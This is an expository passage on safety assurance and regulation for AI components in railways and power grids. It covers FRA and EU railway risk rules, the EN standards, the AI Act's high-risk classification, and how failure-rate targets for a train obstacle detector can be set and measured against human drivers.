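Suppose a railroad has records of 1,200 keys, listing each key's algorithm, the device that holds it, and its delivery and revocation dates. The auditor selects a locomotive whose radio was stolen in March. The records show that the railroad revoked the radio's key the same day, and in a test the other equipment rejects a message made with the old key. The auditor can conclude that the railroad dealt with this theft properly. A larger sample could support a conclusion about key management as a whole. It would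 not rule out an unnoticed copy of a key, because the records contain only the compromises that the railroad discovered.

Good key records give an auditor grounds to believe that messages came from the right devices and arrived unaltered, but a device with a valid key can still send a false message. For example, a camera at a level crossing might use a learned component to look for stalled cars and radio "crossing clear" to approaching trains. If the component misses a grey car in the rain, the train receives an authentic but false message. Section 236.1033 covers only wireless messages, so it would not apply to a detector on the train itself that is connected to the brake computer by cable.

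### FRA's test against the previous level of risk

FRA's rules for approving computer-based train control are in 49 CFR Part 236. Subpart H covers signal and train control products that use processors, and Subpart I covers PTC. Under Subpart H, the railroad writes a Product Safety Plan that describes the product and the railroad operations it will work in, lists its hazards, assesses the risks and explains how the developers verified and tested the design. Subpart I requires a similar PTC Safety Plan, which FRA reviews before it certifies the system.

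Under Subpart H, the railroad must establish, with a high degree of confidence, that a new product will not result in more risk than the previous condition, which is the relevant part of the existing operation. To measure risk, the railroad adds up the cost of deaths, injuries and damage from the accidents concerned and divides the total by the train miles travelled. If the line carries passengers, the railroad also calculates the risk per passenger mile. A "high degree of confidence" means that a credible analysis shows only a very small likelihood that the product is less safe than the previous condition, though FRA does not set a percentage for this.

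An obstacle detector that assists a driver could fail this test even if it prevented collisions. In the following invented example, it brakes for some obstacles that the driver would have seen too late, but also for shadows:

| Cost per million train miles | Driver alone | Driver with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with obstacles | $300,000 | $220,000 |
| Falls during emergency braking | $50,000 | $150,000 |
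| Total | $350,000 | $370,000 |

The supplier could make the detector less sensitive, which would reduce falls but allow more collisions. Both rows depend on how the detector behaves on this line, so the railroad can't complete the table without good estimates of how often the detector misses obstacles and how often it raises false alarms. Subpart H makes evidence of behaviour necessary, which no CIP requirement does for the generator network, but it does not specify how many encounters with obstacles the railroad must test.

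A railroad may use a shorter risk assessment if the product introduces no new hazards and does not increase the severity of existing ones or people's exposure to them. A detector that takes over the driver's lookout is unlikely to qualify. If its training images contained no fog, it could miss people in fog on every train, and that recurring error is a new hazard even though a driver can also miss someone in fog.

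How the detector would come under Subpart I is less clear, because PTC is not required to detect people on the track. The most likely route is a provision on hazard detectors, which traditionally include fences that react to falling rocks. If a railroad connects such a detector to its signal or train control system, PTC must enforce the detector's warnings as the safety plan describes. For an obstacle detector, the plan would have to specify which warnings trigger the brakes and which only alert the crew.

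FRA can require a third party, paid by the railroad but independent of the supplier, to assess a safety plan. Appendix F of the rules describes the assessor's work, which includes examining the hazard analyses and the records of verification and testing. The final report must identify hazards that the supplier or railroad did not handle adequately and set out each party's position on them. It must also list any information that the assessor requested but did not receive in adequate form. This last requirement could matter a lot for a learned component, because if the supplier refused to share its training data on trade secret grounds, FRA would see that in the report.

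### Regulation 402/2013 step by step

In the European Union, Regulation 402/2013 provides a common method for assessing the risks of changes to railways. The organisation responsible for the change, which the regulation calls the proposer, may be a train operator, a track owner or a manufacturer that wants approval for a vehicle. It proceeds as follows:

1. **Significance.** If the change affects safety, the proposer decides whether it is significant. It considers the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change is, whether it can monitor and reverse the change, and what smaller changes have preceded it. If the change is not significant, the proposer records why and does not need to apply the rest of the method.
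2. **System definition.** The proposer describes the system's purpose, functions, boundaries and surroundings.
3. **Hazard record.** It lists the hazards, the measures that control them and the organisation responsible for each measure.
4. **Risk acceptance.** For every hazard whose risk is not negligible, it shows that the risk is acceptable, using one of the three ways described below.
5. **Demonstration.** It turns the measures into safety requirements and demonstrates that the system meets them.
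6. **Independent assessment.** An assessment body examines the work and writes a report. The proposer then declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level.

The obstacle detector on a driverless train would almost certainly count as a significant change, because a failure could kill someone, the technology is new to main-line railways, and monitoring is difficult. For example, if the detector misses a deer that jumps clear in time, there may be no sign of the error.

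The proposer can accept a risk by following a code of practice, by comparing the system with a reference system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. A code of practice must normally be widely recognised in the railway sector and relevant to the hazard. Established standards could cover a failed power supply in the detector's computer, but no similarly recognised code covers identifying people in fog.

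A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, and its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings must be similar to those of the system being assessed. A driverless metro in a closed tunnel would not qualify as a reference for a train on a regional line with level crossings. An earlier train with the same detector might qualify, but if the supplier has since retrained the detector, the proposer would have to show that the two versions behave alike. A human driver is also difficult to use as a reference, for similar reasons.

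The most important hazards are left for explicit estimation. The proposer estimates how often an accident would happen and how severe it would be, then compares the result with a criterion. For some technical failures, this criterion is a numerical rate from a 2015 amendment.

Part of the hazard record might look like this, with all entries invented:

| Hazard | Measure | Way of accepting the risk | Responsible |
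|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's computer loses power | Train brakes automatically | Code of practice | Train manufacturer |
| Needless emergency braking makes passengers fall | Limit on braking force | Reference system: an automatic train already in similar service | Train operator |
| Detector misses a person in fog | Lower speed in poor visibility; minimum detection rate | Explicit estimation | Detector supplier and train operator |

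An assessor can check the first measure by disconnecting the power and watching the brakes. The fog entry requires far more evidence. The supplier has to show how often the detector misses people in different densities of fog, and the operator has to show that the train can recognise poor visibility before it relies on the detector. If the record marks both hazards as "controlled", a reader can't tell that one conclusion is much weaker than the other.

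The proposer appoints the assessment body, unless other legislation has designated one. The body must be accredited or officially recognised and must not take part in designing, building or operating the system. It judges whether the proposer applied the method suitably and whether the results are sound. Its report states the scope and limits of the assessment, the checks it made, any noncompliance it found, and its conclusions. The proposer may disagree with part of the report but must document and justify the disagreement.

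The regulation does not require the assessment body to run its own tests, so an assessor could judge the detector largely from the supplier's recordings and results. GAO ranks such evidence as weaker than direct examination. A careful assessor might ask to choose some of the test scenes, or to watch a trial in which the supplier doesn't know where the dummies are.

Permission to run the train is separate from the assessment report. The European Union Agency for Railways authorises vehicles that will run in several member states. For a vehicle that will run in only one, the applicant can choose between the Agency and the national safety authority.

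### What the EN standards contribute

Regulation 402/2013 sets out how to judge a risk but gives little engineering detail. Much of the technical evidence comes from three European standards, which proposers can use as codes of practice for many hazards.

EN 50126 divides a system's life into twelve phases. The first five run from the concept to an architecture with requirements assigned to each subsystem. Design, manufacture, integration and validation follow, and the last phases cover acceptance, operation and disposal. An assessor can use the phases to check, for example, whether engineers completed the risk analysis before writing the detector's requirements.

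EN 50129 covers safety-related electronics for signalling and describes the contents of a safety case. The safety case defines the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, and refers to the safety cases of other equipment the system relies on. The technical part has to explain why the system remains safe when a component fails. This requirement suits a broken camera well but is harder to apply to a detector that classifies a crouching child as a bush while its hardware is working.

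EN 50716, published in 2023, covers software in signalling and on trains. It replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657, which covered the two areas separately. The standard prescribes roles, documents and development techniques, with stricter requirements at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL is a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously and how rigorously engineers must develop it. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the Copenhagen metro, where the interlocking is SIL 4 and the door control is SIL 3.

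A developer could apply EN 50716 to much of the detector's ordinary software, including the program that reads the cameras and the code that carries out the neural network's arithmetic. The standard is harder to apply to the network's parameters, because an engineer has nothing to compare an individual parameter with. A supplier might argue that the parameters fall under the standard's rules for preparing and checking configuration data, such as the track layout that engineers load into an interlocking, but an engineer can compare each entry in a track layout with the real track.

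In a table of software techniques, EN 50128 advised against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" from SIL 1 upwards. That entry concerned software that uses AI to respond to faults, so it doesn't establish whether a learned component may be used to monitor the track. EN 50716 sets no binding test of whether training data are adequate, and no minimum performance for a learned component in conditions absent from those data. A supplier could meet EN 50716's requirements for the software around a learned detector and still have no accepted way to show that the detector recognises people.

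Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, also consider current standards in general incomplete for AI, and they call for dedicated safety specifications. They report that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it, and give obstacle detection as an example of a function that needs a higher level of trust. As employees of a manufacturer, they have an interest in clearer rules but little reason to understate how much their industry already uses AI.

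### The AutomatedTrain demonstration

The German research project AutomatedTrain presented a driverless train in Berlin-Spandau on September 8, 2026, as Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports. The project's nine partners include Deutsche Bahn, Siemens Mobility and Bosch. According to the partners' own handbook, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a Siemens Mireo starts up on command, checks itself, drives from its siding to a platform and later returns to park. Its sensors scan for objects on and beside the track, and software compares these with a digital map to avoid classifying a signal post as an obstacle. The train can then sound its horn, brake or alert the control centre.

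In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, Marc Ludwig, head of the company's rail infrastructure business, says the project demonstrates that fully automated driving is feasible "in open rail systems". The handbook supports a narrower conclusion, because the Mireo ran in a protected environment, on track equipped with the European Train Control System (ETCS), at no more than 40 km/h and with a safety driver on board. With the braking rate assumed earlier, a train can stop from that speed in about 62 metres, a ninth of the distance it needs at 120 km/h. A detector with enough range for a depot may therefore be of little use on a regional line.

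The project also collected evidence in normal traffic. Bosch's detector ran in "shadow mode" on a Stuttgart commuter train, processing sensor data without controlling the train. This is a safe way to test how a detector performs with real weather, stations and passengers. However, Digitale Schiene Deutschland notes that this train and the Mireo had nearly identical hardware but different software. An assessor therefore could not combine the Stuttgart detection results with the Mireo's braking tests as if they described one system.

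TÜV Süd, an independent safety assessor, examined the project's architecture and requirements, which the partners developed under the first five phases of EN 50126. The handbook reports no similar assessment of either finished detector. It also gives no detection or false alarm rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the trains recognised obstacles.

Siemens describes the results as groundwork for standardisation and "the subsequent approval of such technologies". The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that driverless trains will not enter commercial service immediately, and that authorisation comes after standardisation. Some of the equipment is also unfinished. The partners specified a computing platform for automated driving, which Digitale Schiene Deutschland calls a basis for developing a safe onboard computer. The system for diagnosing sensor faults is still a laboratory prototype.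 Before a version of the train could carry passengers, its proposer would have to complete the remaining development phases, validate the detector in the conditions of the intended route, and obtain an assessment of the system as built.

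## Rules and guidance written for AI in infrastructure

The grid and railway rules contain hardly any requirements for training data or for a neural network's error rate. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in stages, has requirements for both, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, so a developer first has to determine whether a component is high-risk. The obstacle detector is, but most of the Act does not apply to it. The generator network would face the full requirements if it were high-risk, but its supplier can plausibly deny that it is.

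### How the Act classifies a component

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Both examples fit this definition, but a relay that opens a circuit breaker at a fixed current does not, because engineers wrote its rule.

Under the AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current entry on critical infrastructure. The entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not list railways.

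An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, and if that law requires a third party to assess the product before it enters service. The directive on rail interoperability is one of these laws.

Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) redefined in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, determines the intended purpose. The law now excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

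Recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without, such as a system that monitors water pressure. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not qualify, so a neural network that searches a control room's network traffic for intruders is not high-risk under this entry, although a security auditor would still examine it closely.

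### Is the generator network a safety component?

The generator network is clearly used in the supply of electricity. Its supplier could argue that its purpose is to find the cheapest outputs, which is performance optimisation, and that a separate calculation protects the lines. That calculation follows written formulas, so it is not an AI system and the Act does not cover it.

The argument for including the network is that its failure could endanger people. If it proposes an action that would overload a line and nobody notices, the line may disconnect and a region may lose power, including people who rely on medical equipment at home. The clause on dangerous failures applies whatever the provider's stated purpose, but it doesn't specify whether to judge the network alone or together with the checks around it. With the staff and the separate calculation in place, a bad proposal would normally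 be discarded. The clause mentions health and safety but not property, so a supplier could argue that damage to a transformer is not enough for it to apply.

An operator that keeps both checks can reasonably argue that the neural network is not a safety component. That argument would be hard to make if the network set generator outputs directly.

A provider can also claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The exemption would be hard to claim if staff accept a new proposal every five minutes, since the network then strongly influences their decisions. The provider must document its reasoning before the system enters service, register the system, and give authorities the documentation on request. These duties apply only to systems that Annex III covers, so a provider that denies that the network is a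 safety component could argue that it does not have to give authorities this documentation.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2, 2026, but released drafts for comment in May. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, the drafts make the infrastructure entry narrow, with several conditions that must all hold. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The drafts came out before the Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component, so a provider should compare any example in them with the amended law.

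### The separate route for rail

The obstacle detector is easier to classify. It is a high-risk system under the product route because its purpose is to prevent collisions and a new type of train needs third-party assessment before it can enter service.

But the rail directive is in Section B of Annex I. For products in that section, Article 2(2) removes almost all of the Act's direct duties, including those on data, accuracy and logging. The classification rule still applies, as do an article on testing in real conditions and a group of final provisions, some of which amend other laws.

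One of these provisions, Article 106, concerns the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), the detailed EU requirements for trains and track. Since July 27, 2026, the Commission has had to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts such rules for AI safety components. According to a recital in the official text on EUR-Lex, the sector laws will contain corresponding requirements "in due course".

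The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B and obliges the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules in time for them to apply by August 2, 2028. It sets no such deadline for rail. Until the Commission changes the TSIs, the evidence for the detector will have to come mainly from the risk assessment under Regulation 402/2013 and from standards that contain little about training data.

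The article on testing may be useful sooner. It lets member states permit real-world tests of Section B systems, so that developers can check the systems against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The state must first set out detailed rules and notify the Commission. A railway could use such a test to measure how often a detector misses people in fog, even though no rail law yet requires the result in that form.

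### What evidence a high-risk system needs

If the generator network were high-risk, its provider would have to meet the requirements below. The examples of evidence are invented.

| Requirement | Possible evidence for the generator network |
|---|---|
| Data: relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible | Number of training cases for each line outage, with a note that none combines an outage with very strong wind |
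| Testing: before entry into service, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | Test of whether no more than 1 proposal in 10,000 overloads a line |
| Accuracy and robustness: an appropriate level, stated in the instructions for use | Overload rate with correct measurements and with one faulty sensor |
| Logging: automatic recording of relevant events throughout the system's life | Inputs, proposal, time and model version for every run |
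| Human oversight: staff can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Display of line loadings, and a button that switches to the conventional calculation |
| Technical documentation: test reports, design choices and the reasons for the chosen metrics | Signed and dated reports, with an explanation of why the overload rate matters |

Several of these entries are evidence of behaviour, and a company could pass a CIP audit without producing any of them. The testing rule is particularly helpful because the provider must choose its threshold before seeing the results and cannot lower it afterwards so that the network passes.

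The Act leaves the threshold to the provider. One provider might test the overload rate, while another might report that its proposals cost on average 0.3% more than the best solution (an invented figure). The second result could look excellent even if the proposals overloaded a line every afternoon. The provider must explain why its metric is appropriate, so an authority could challenge the choice, but the law contains no number for the authority to cite.

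The data rules leave similar room for judgement. Data must reflect the particular setting in which the system will work, and the Act presumes that a system trained and tested on such data meets this duty. Five years of records from the operator's own grid would probably be enough to meet it. But the provider would still have a separate duty to show that the data are "sufficiently representative", and those records may contain only a few serious outages.

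Human oversight requires both suitable design and training. Staff must be able to disregard a proposal, and the provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A clear screen and a training course would support compliance, but only experiments or operating records can establish how often staff catch a bad proposal.

The Act also requires resilience against attacks, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause errors. This requirement goes beyond the access controls checked in a normal security audit. A tester might alter a few measurements and see whether the learned component proposes an action that would cause an overload.

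### Who assesses the evidence

No outside body has to check this evidence before the generator network enters service. Article 43 assigns critical infrastructure systems to "internal control", a form of self-assessment that Annex VI describes:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies.
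3. It verifies that the design process, the development process and the plans for monitoring the system in service match that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. An authority can later demand proof of compliance, but it may have no reason to look until something goes wrong. If the operator develops the network for its own use, it assesses itself as both provider and user. Most of the evidence would therefore come from the organisation's own management, a source GAO ranks below an unbiased third party.

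The rules for biometric systems are stricter. A provider of remote facial recognition must use an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. A face recognition camera at a station may therefore need outside assessment, while a neural network for a national grid does not. The Commission can extend outside assessment to infrastructure without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

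Regulation 402/2013 requires an independent body to examine the risk assessment for the obstacle detector. The body can question the supplier's choice of test scenes or the detector's miss rate, but rail law has no detailed AI requirements for it to apply.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Omnibus moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. According to its recitals, the delay is due to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

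The missing documents are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies, have a joint committee working on AI standards, but the Omnibus still described the work as delayed in July 2026. Without a standard, the provider must describe its own solution in detail, and an authority may disagree with that solution. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so operators should not plan on a further extension.

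The Act will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that installs its first generator network in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private operators without meeting the new requirements. A developer may retrain a neural network every few months, so how long a system stays exempt will depend largely on whether new parameters count as a significant design change.

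### The rail suppliers' objections

UNIFE (2025), the association of European rail suppliers, asked the Commission in July 2025 to pause the Act for 24 months and to regulate AI in trains through rail law. It argued that rail projects are too slow for sudden changes. Up to seven years can pass between signing a contract and authorising a new type of train, production typically takes another seven to ten, and the trains then run for more than 30 years. A new requirement halfway through could force a supplier to redo work that an authority had approved. UNIFE accepted that the high-risk rules should focus mainly on AI in passenger or freight service, including automatic train operation, but it wanted any new requirements to fit existing rail safety law so that suppliers would not have to repeat work.

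The suppliers got part of what they wanted. The Omnibus gave Annex I systems another 12 months, and its exemption for existing designs resembles UNIFE's request to protect systems that authorities had already certified. UNIFE also wanted metros and trams to be treated like main-line trains, which were already in Section B. Metros and trams had been left out because the TSIs do not cover them. Annex III doesn't name urban rail either, so it is unclear how the Act would classify an obstacle detector on a metro.

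There are good reasons to doubt that existing rail law is enough. A recital in the Omnibus describes the Act's requirements as complementing product law because they address AI-specific problems such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency. The gaps in EN 50716 support this view, as does the call by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues for dedicated safety specifications. The long life of trains is another reason to avoid broad exemptions, since a detector that misses people in fog could remain in use for decades.

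UNIFE's argument about procedure is stronger. Regulation 402/2013 already requires a hazard record and an independent assessment, and a second file covering the same tests would add cost without making the train safer. Adding the missing data and performance requirements to the TSIs would avoid that duplication, and UNIFE itself called for rail-specific AI standards. But the evidence required for the detector will not improve until the Commission or the standards bodies write those requirements.

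### American guidance without legal force

The United States has no comparable law for AI in power grids. An executive order from June 2026, mainly a security measure, directs federal agencies to protect infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity (Mondaq, 2026). It is unsettled whether a company faces the same enforcement when an AI-driven decision breaks a reliability standard as when a person does (Mondaq, 2026). Even unintentional violations can bring substantial penalties, which gives an operator some reason to test its generator network before an accident.

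NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations leaves the final decision with the human operator. The generator network fits this arrangement as long as it only makes proposals. The paper does not require companies to produce evidence of how a network behaves, and NERC's auditors cannot report a company for ignoring it.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the technology, consider whether a task needs AI at all, set up governance and assurance, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The assurance principle includes continuous testing and evaluation of models, so operators are expected to produce evidence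 of how their models behave. But operators have to choose the tests and pass marks themselves, and nobody audits the result.

The US standards institute NIST is working on a profile that would adapt its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. The general framework, published in 2023, already recommends measuring performance under conditions similar to actual use and documenting how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development. For the obstacle detector, this would mean testing it in November weather on a branch line, or stating that this had not been tested. NIST does not audit companies against the framework, but a customer could write parts of it into a contract.

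EPRI's SAFERai.power, which began in August 2026, is the most specific of these efforts for grid operators. T&D World reports that it will produce an open-source assessment toolkit and a risk framework covering failure modes, levels of autonomy and safeguards. It will also produce "evidence packages", templates in which both the supplier and the utility document the risks of an AI system. Having both document the risks could help with the generator network, because the supplier knows the training data and the utility knows which outages occur on its grid.

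The value of the packages will depend on what the templates require. A supplier could truthfully write that its network may overload lines during rare outages without measuring how often this happens. A template that required the overload rate for each type of outage would give an auditor much more evidence. More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, Microsoft and Nvidia. NERC's membership does not allow its auditors to demand a package, but it could make it easier to make a successful template mandatory later.

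State utility commissions, which oversee electricity prices and utilities' investments, could also ask for such evidence. None had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026, according to Mondaq. Only Arizona's commission has opened a formal inquiry, under docket AU-00000A-26-0060. It asked electricity, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and planned a workshop for October 2026. The answers should show where utilities use AI, but descriptions of use can't replace test results. A utility could also answer every question without mentioning a neural network that proposes generator outputs every few minutes, because such a network doesn't clearly belong to forecasting, procurement or planning.

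## Stating the behaviour that has to be shown

Neither Regulation 402/2013 nor the AI Act sets a number for how often an obstacle detector may miss a person, so the supplier has to propose one and defend it. The number means little unless the supplier also explains what it measures, because "the detector finds 99% of people" could refer to photographs or to encounters on the track, and a detector could reach 99% on one and do badly on the other.

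### The parts of a claim

Evidence can support or refute a claim if it states a function, an operating domain, a dangerous failure, an acceptable rate and a level of confidence. For the obstacle detector, such a claim might look like this (all values are invented):

| Part | Claim for the obstacle detector |
|---|---|
| Function | Report every person in the train's clearance envelope to the brake computer |
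| Operating domain | One named regional line, speeds up to 120 km/h, day and night, air clear enough to see 600 metres |
| Dangerous failure | No report by the time the train is 600 metres from the person or, if the person comes into view later, no report within one second |
| Acceptable rate | At most 1 failure in 100 encounters |
| Confidence | 95% |

The 600 metres come from the braking distance. At the braking rate assumed earlier, a train travelling at 120 km/h needs about 556 metres to stop, and it covers another 33 metres in the second the detector may take to report. If the detector reported a standing person only at 400 metres, the report would be correct, but the train would still hit the person at about 63 km/h.

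If the test has a confidence level of 95%, a detector whose true failure rate is above 1 in 100 encounters has at most a 5% chance of passing.

A score per picture can be very different from a score per encounter. Suppose a train approaches a standing person from 800 metres away and its camera takes ten pictures a second, 240 in total. A detector that recognises the person in every picture from 500 metres onwards is right in 150 of them, but it fails in this encounter because its first report comes too late. Another detector recognises the person for one second at 650 metres and then loses them. It is right in only 10 pictures, but the brake computer receives its report in time.

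The supplier needs several claims of this kind. In the keynote *safe.trAIn* (2025), Marc Zeller of Siemens distinguishes heavy obstacles that endanger the passengers, such as trees, rocks and cars, from people on the track, who are themselves in danger. A detector may be much better at finding a lorry than a child, so a combined figure could hide a weakness.

A claim about unjustified emergency braking has to give a rate per hour of running, because a false alarm can occur when there is no obstacle. At ten pictures a second, a detector processes 36,000 pictures an hour. If one picture in a million triggered the brakes by mistake (an invented rate), the train would make an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of running.

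### From missed obstacles to a hazard rate

Safety engineers call each occasion on which a safety function has to work a "demand", which has nothing to do with demand for electricity. For the detector, a demand is one obstacle on the track. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the detector fails on one such occasion. The hazard rate follows from a simple relation:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

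Suppose a train encounters one obstacle per 10,000 hours of running (an invented rate) and the detector's PFD is 1%. The hazard rate is then 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one missed obstacle per million train-hours. A fleet of 200 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would encounter 100 obstacles a year, and its detectors would miss one of them. At the false alarm rate above, the fleet would also make 36,000 unnecessary emergency stops a year.

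The demand rate depends on the line, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends mainly on the detector, so they need different evidence. The train operator can estimate the demand rate from incident records and drivers' reports, while the supplier has to test the detector to estimate the PFD. If a new housing estate doubles the number of people who cross the track, the hazard rate doubles even though the detector works as well as before, and a fence could bring the rate down again.

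Failing to detect an obstacle doesn't always lead to an accident, because another safeguard may prevent the collision. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), from a European research programme, accounts for such safeguards when it sets integrity levels for three modules of an automated train. For example, automatic train protection stops a train from exceeding its speed limit, even if the driving software commands a higher speed. The analysts assumed that the safeguards work independently of the new modules. They also had to reassess the safeguards' effectiveness, since engineers had designed them for trains with drivers.

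Europe's Rail's results show why a supplier shouldn't choose a target for convenience. The designers had assumed that the automatic driving module needed only "basic integrity", the lowest and cheapest level, but Europe's Rail could not confirm that this was suitable. A separate part of the programme covers perception. If a driverless train fails to detect a person, few safeguards remain apart from the chance that the person gets out of the way.

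### Competing targets for the detector

Thomas and Conrad note that published analyses partly disagree on how reliable a train's perception should be. They report that Braband and colleagues used explicit risk estimation for selected automated driving functions and arrived at targets from SIL 1 up to SIL 3, the latter only in exceptional cases.

A SIL corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. With the invented demand rate of one obstacle per 10,000 hours, the ranges in EN 50129 translate into these PFDs:

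| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding PFD |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.01% to 0.1% |

The safe.trAIn project chose a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1%, which is on the boundary between safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2 in this example. On a line with ten times as many obstacles, the same PFD would only just reach SIL 1. To achieve a SIL, a detector must also meet that level's development requirements. Zeller points out that no standard contains a generally accepted method for showing that an AI system fulfils a SIL.

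The project counts failures per demand because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. It treats the PFD as 1 − recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the detector finds:

recall = obstacles found / (obstacles found + obstacles missed)

Developers can calculate recall from recorded or simulated scenes in which they know where the obstacles are. Recall equals the success rate per demand only if they count encounters, treat late detections as misses, and use scenes whose obstacles resemble those that trains will encounter in service.

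Sources differ on where the 1% comes from. Thomas and Conrad present it as an extension of the risk analysis by Braband and colleagues. Zeller derives it from the aim of being "overall as good as driver", which is a comparison with a reference system, and cites an earlier German project, ATO-Risk, and further analysis. An assessor would need to know which account applies, because a risk analysis depends on estimates of accidents and barriers, while a comparison with drivers depends on measurements of drivers.

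### Measurements of train drivers

Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that a human driver can legally serve as the reference system. Both work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, but the paper is not its official position. Regulation 402/2013 requires a reference system to have similar, not identical, functions and interfaces, and they report a consensus that colour cameras are similar to the human eye. A supplier could therefore compare a camera-based detector with a driver for each function. A detector with different sensors would need another route to approval but still have to be at least as safe as the driver.

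The centre funded experiments in two train simulators, one with 25 qualified drivers who averaged about ten years of experience, and the other with 18 who averaged about seven. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight track. The orange matched German railway safety jackets. Drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h, under different train protection systems or by sight alone, and sounded the horn when they saw a cube.

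The experiments produced 711 recorded reactions. For each one, the published data include the reaction time, the distance to the cube and the time left before the train would reach it. Tagiew and Balaji consider reaction time the most informative measure here because the cubes appeared suddenly at a known distance. They show its distribution for 35 combinations of speed, size, contrast and protection system, rather than a single average.

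How much a slow reaction matters depends on the train's speed. With the braking rate assumed earlier, a train at 100 km/h can stop in about 386 metres, so a driver who sees a cube at 800 metres has almost 15 seconds to react. At 160 km/h the train needs about 988 metres and could not stop in time even if the driver reacted instantly.

Calculating a PFD requires a count of missed cubes, which the data don't include. If every driver had completed the planned routes, there would have been 756 encounters, 45 more than the recorded reactions. These 45 may be missed cubes, lost recordings or both. Even if all 45 were misses, the drivers would have missed about 6% of the cubes. The figure could be higher in service, because these drivers knew that cubes would appear and saw one every four or five minutes. A driver who encounters one obstacle in 10,000 hours is unlikely to be as alert.

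Tagiew and Balaji also collect detection distances from earlier field experiments:

| Target | Distance at detection |
|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day (Germany, median) | 400 m |
| Person without a safety jacket, by day (Germany, median) | 240 m |
| Person with or without a safety jacket, at night (Germany, median) | under 60 m |
| Adult-sized target in clear daylight (Russia, mean) | 323 m |
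| Child-sized target in clear daylight (Russia, mean) | 186 m |

At 120 km/h, all these distances are shorter than the braking distance. If a driver saw a person at 240 metres and braked at once, the train would still hit them at about 90 km/h. The train could stop within 60 metres only if it were travelling at about 39 km/h or less.

These distances help to explain why drivers appear unable to avoid most collisions. Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, estimated from two years of accidents in an undisclosed European region that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval about 16% to 40%) and 12% across all conditions.

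### Does a low human figure justify a low target?

If today's railway is acceptably safe with drivers who avert 28% of collisions, a supplier could argue that a detector need not do much better. *Analysing Railway Accidents* treats the driver's performance as a minimum for autonomous trains. A much stricter target could also keep a detector that would save lives out of service, while drivers continued to miss the same obstacles. Some of the research came from Futurail, which develops driverless trains and would benefit from an achievable target.

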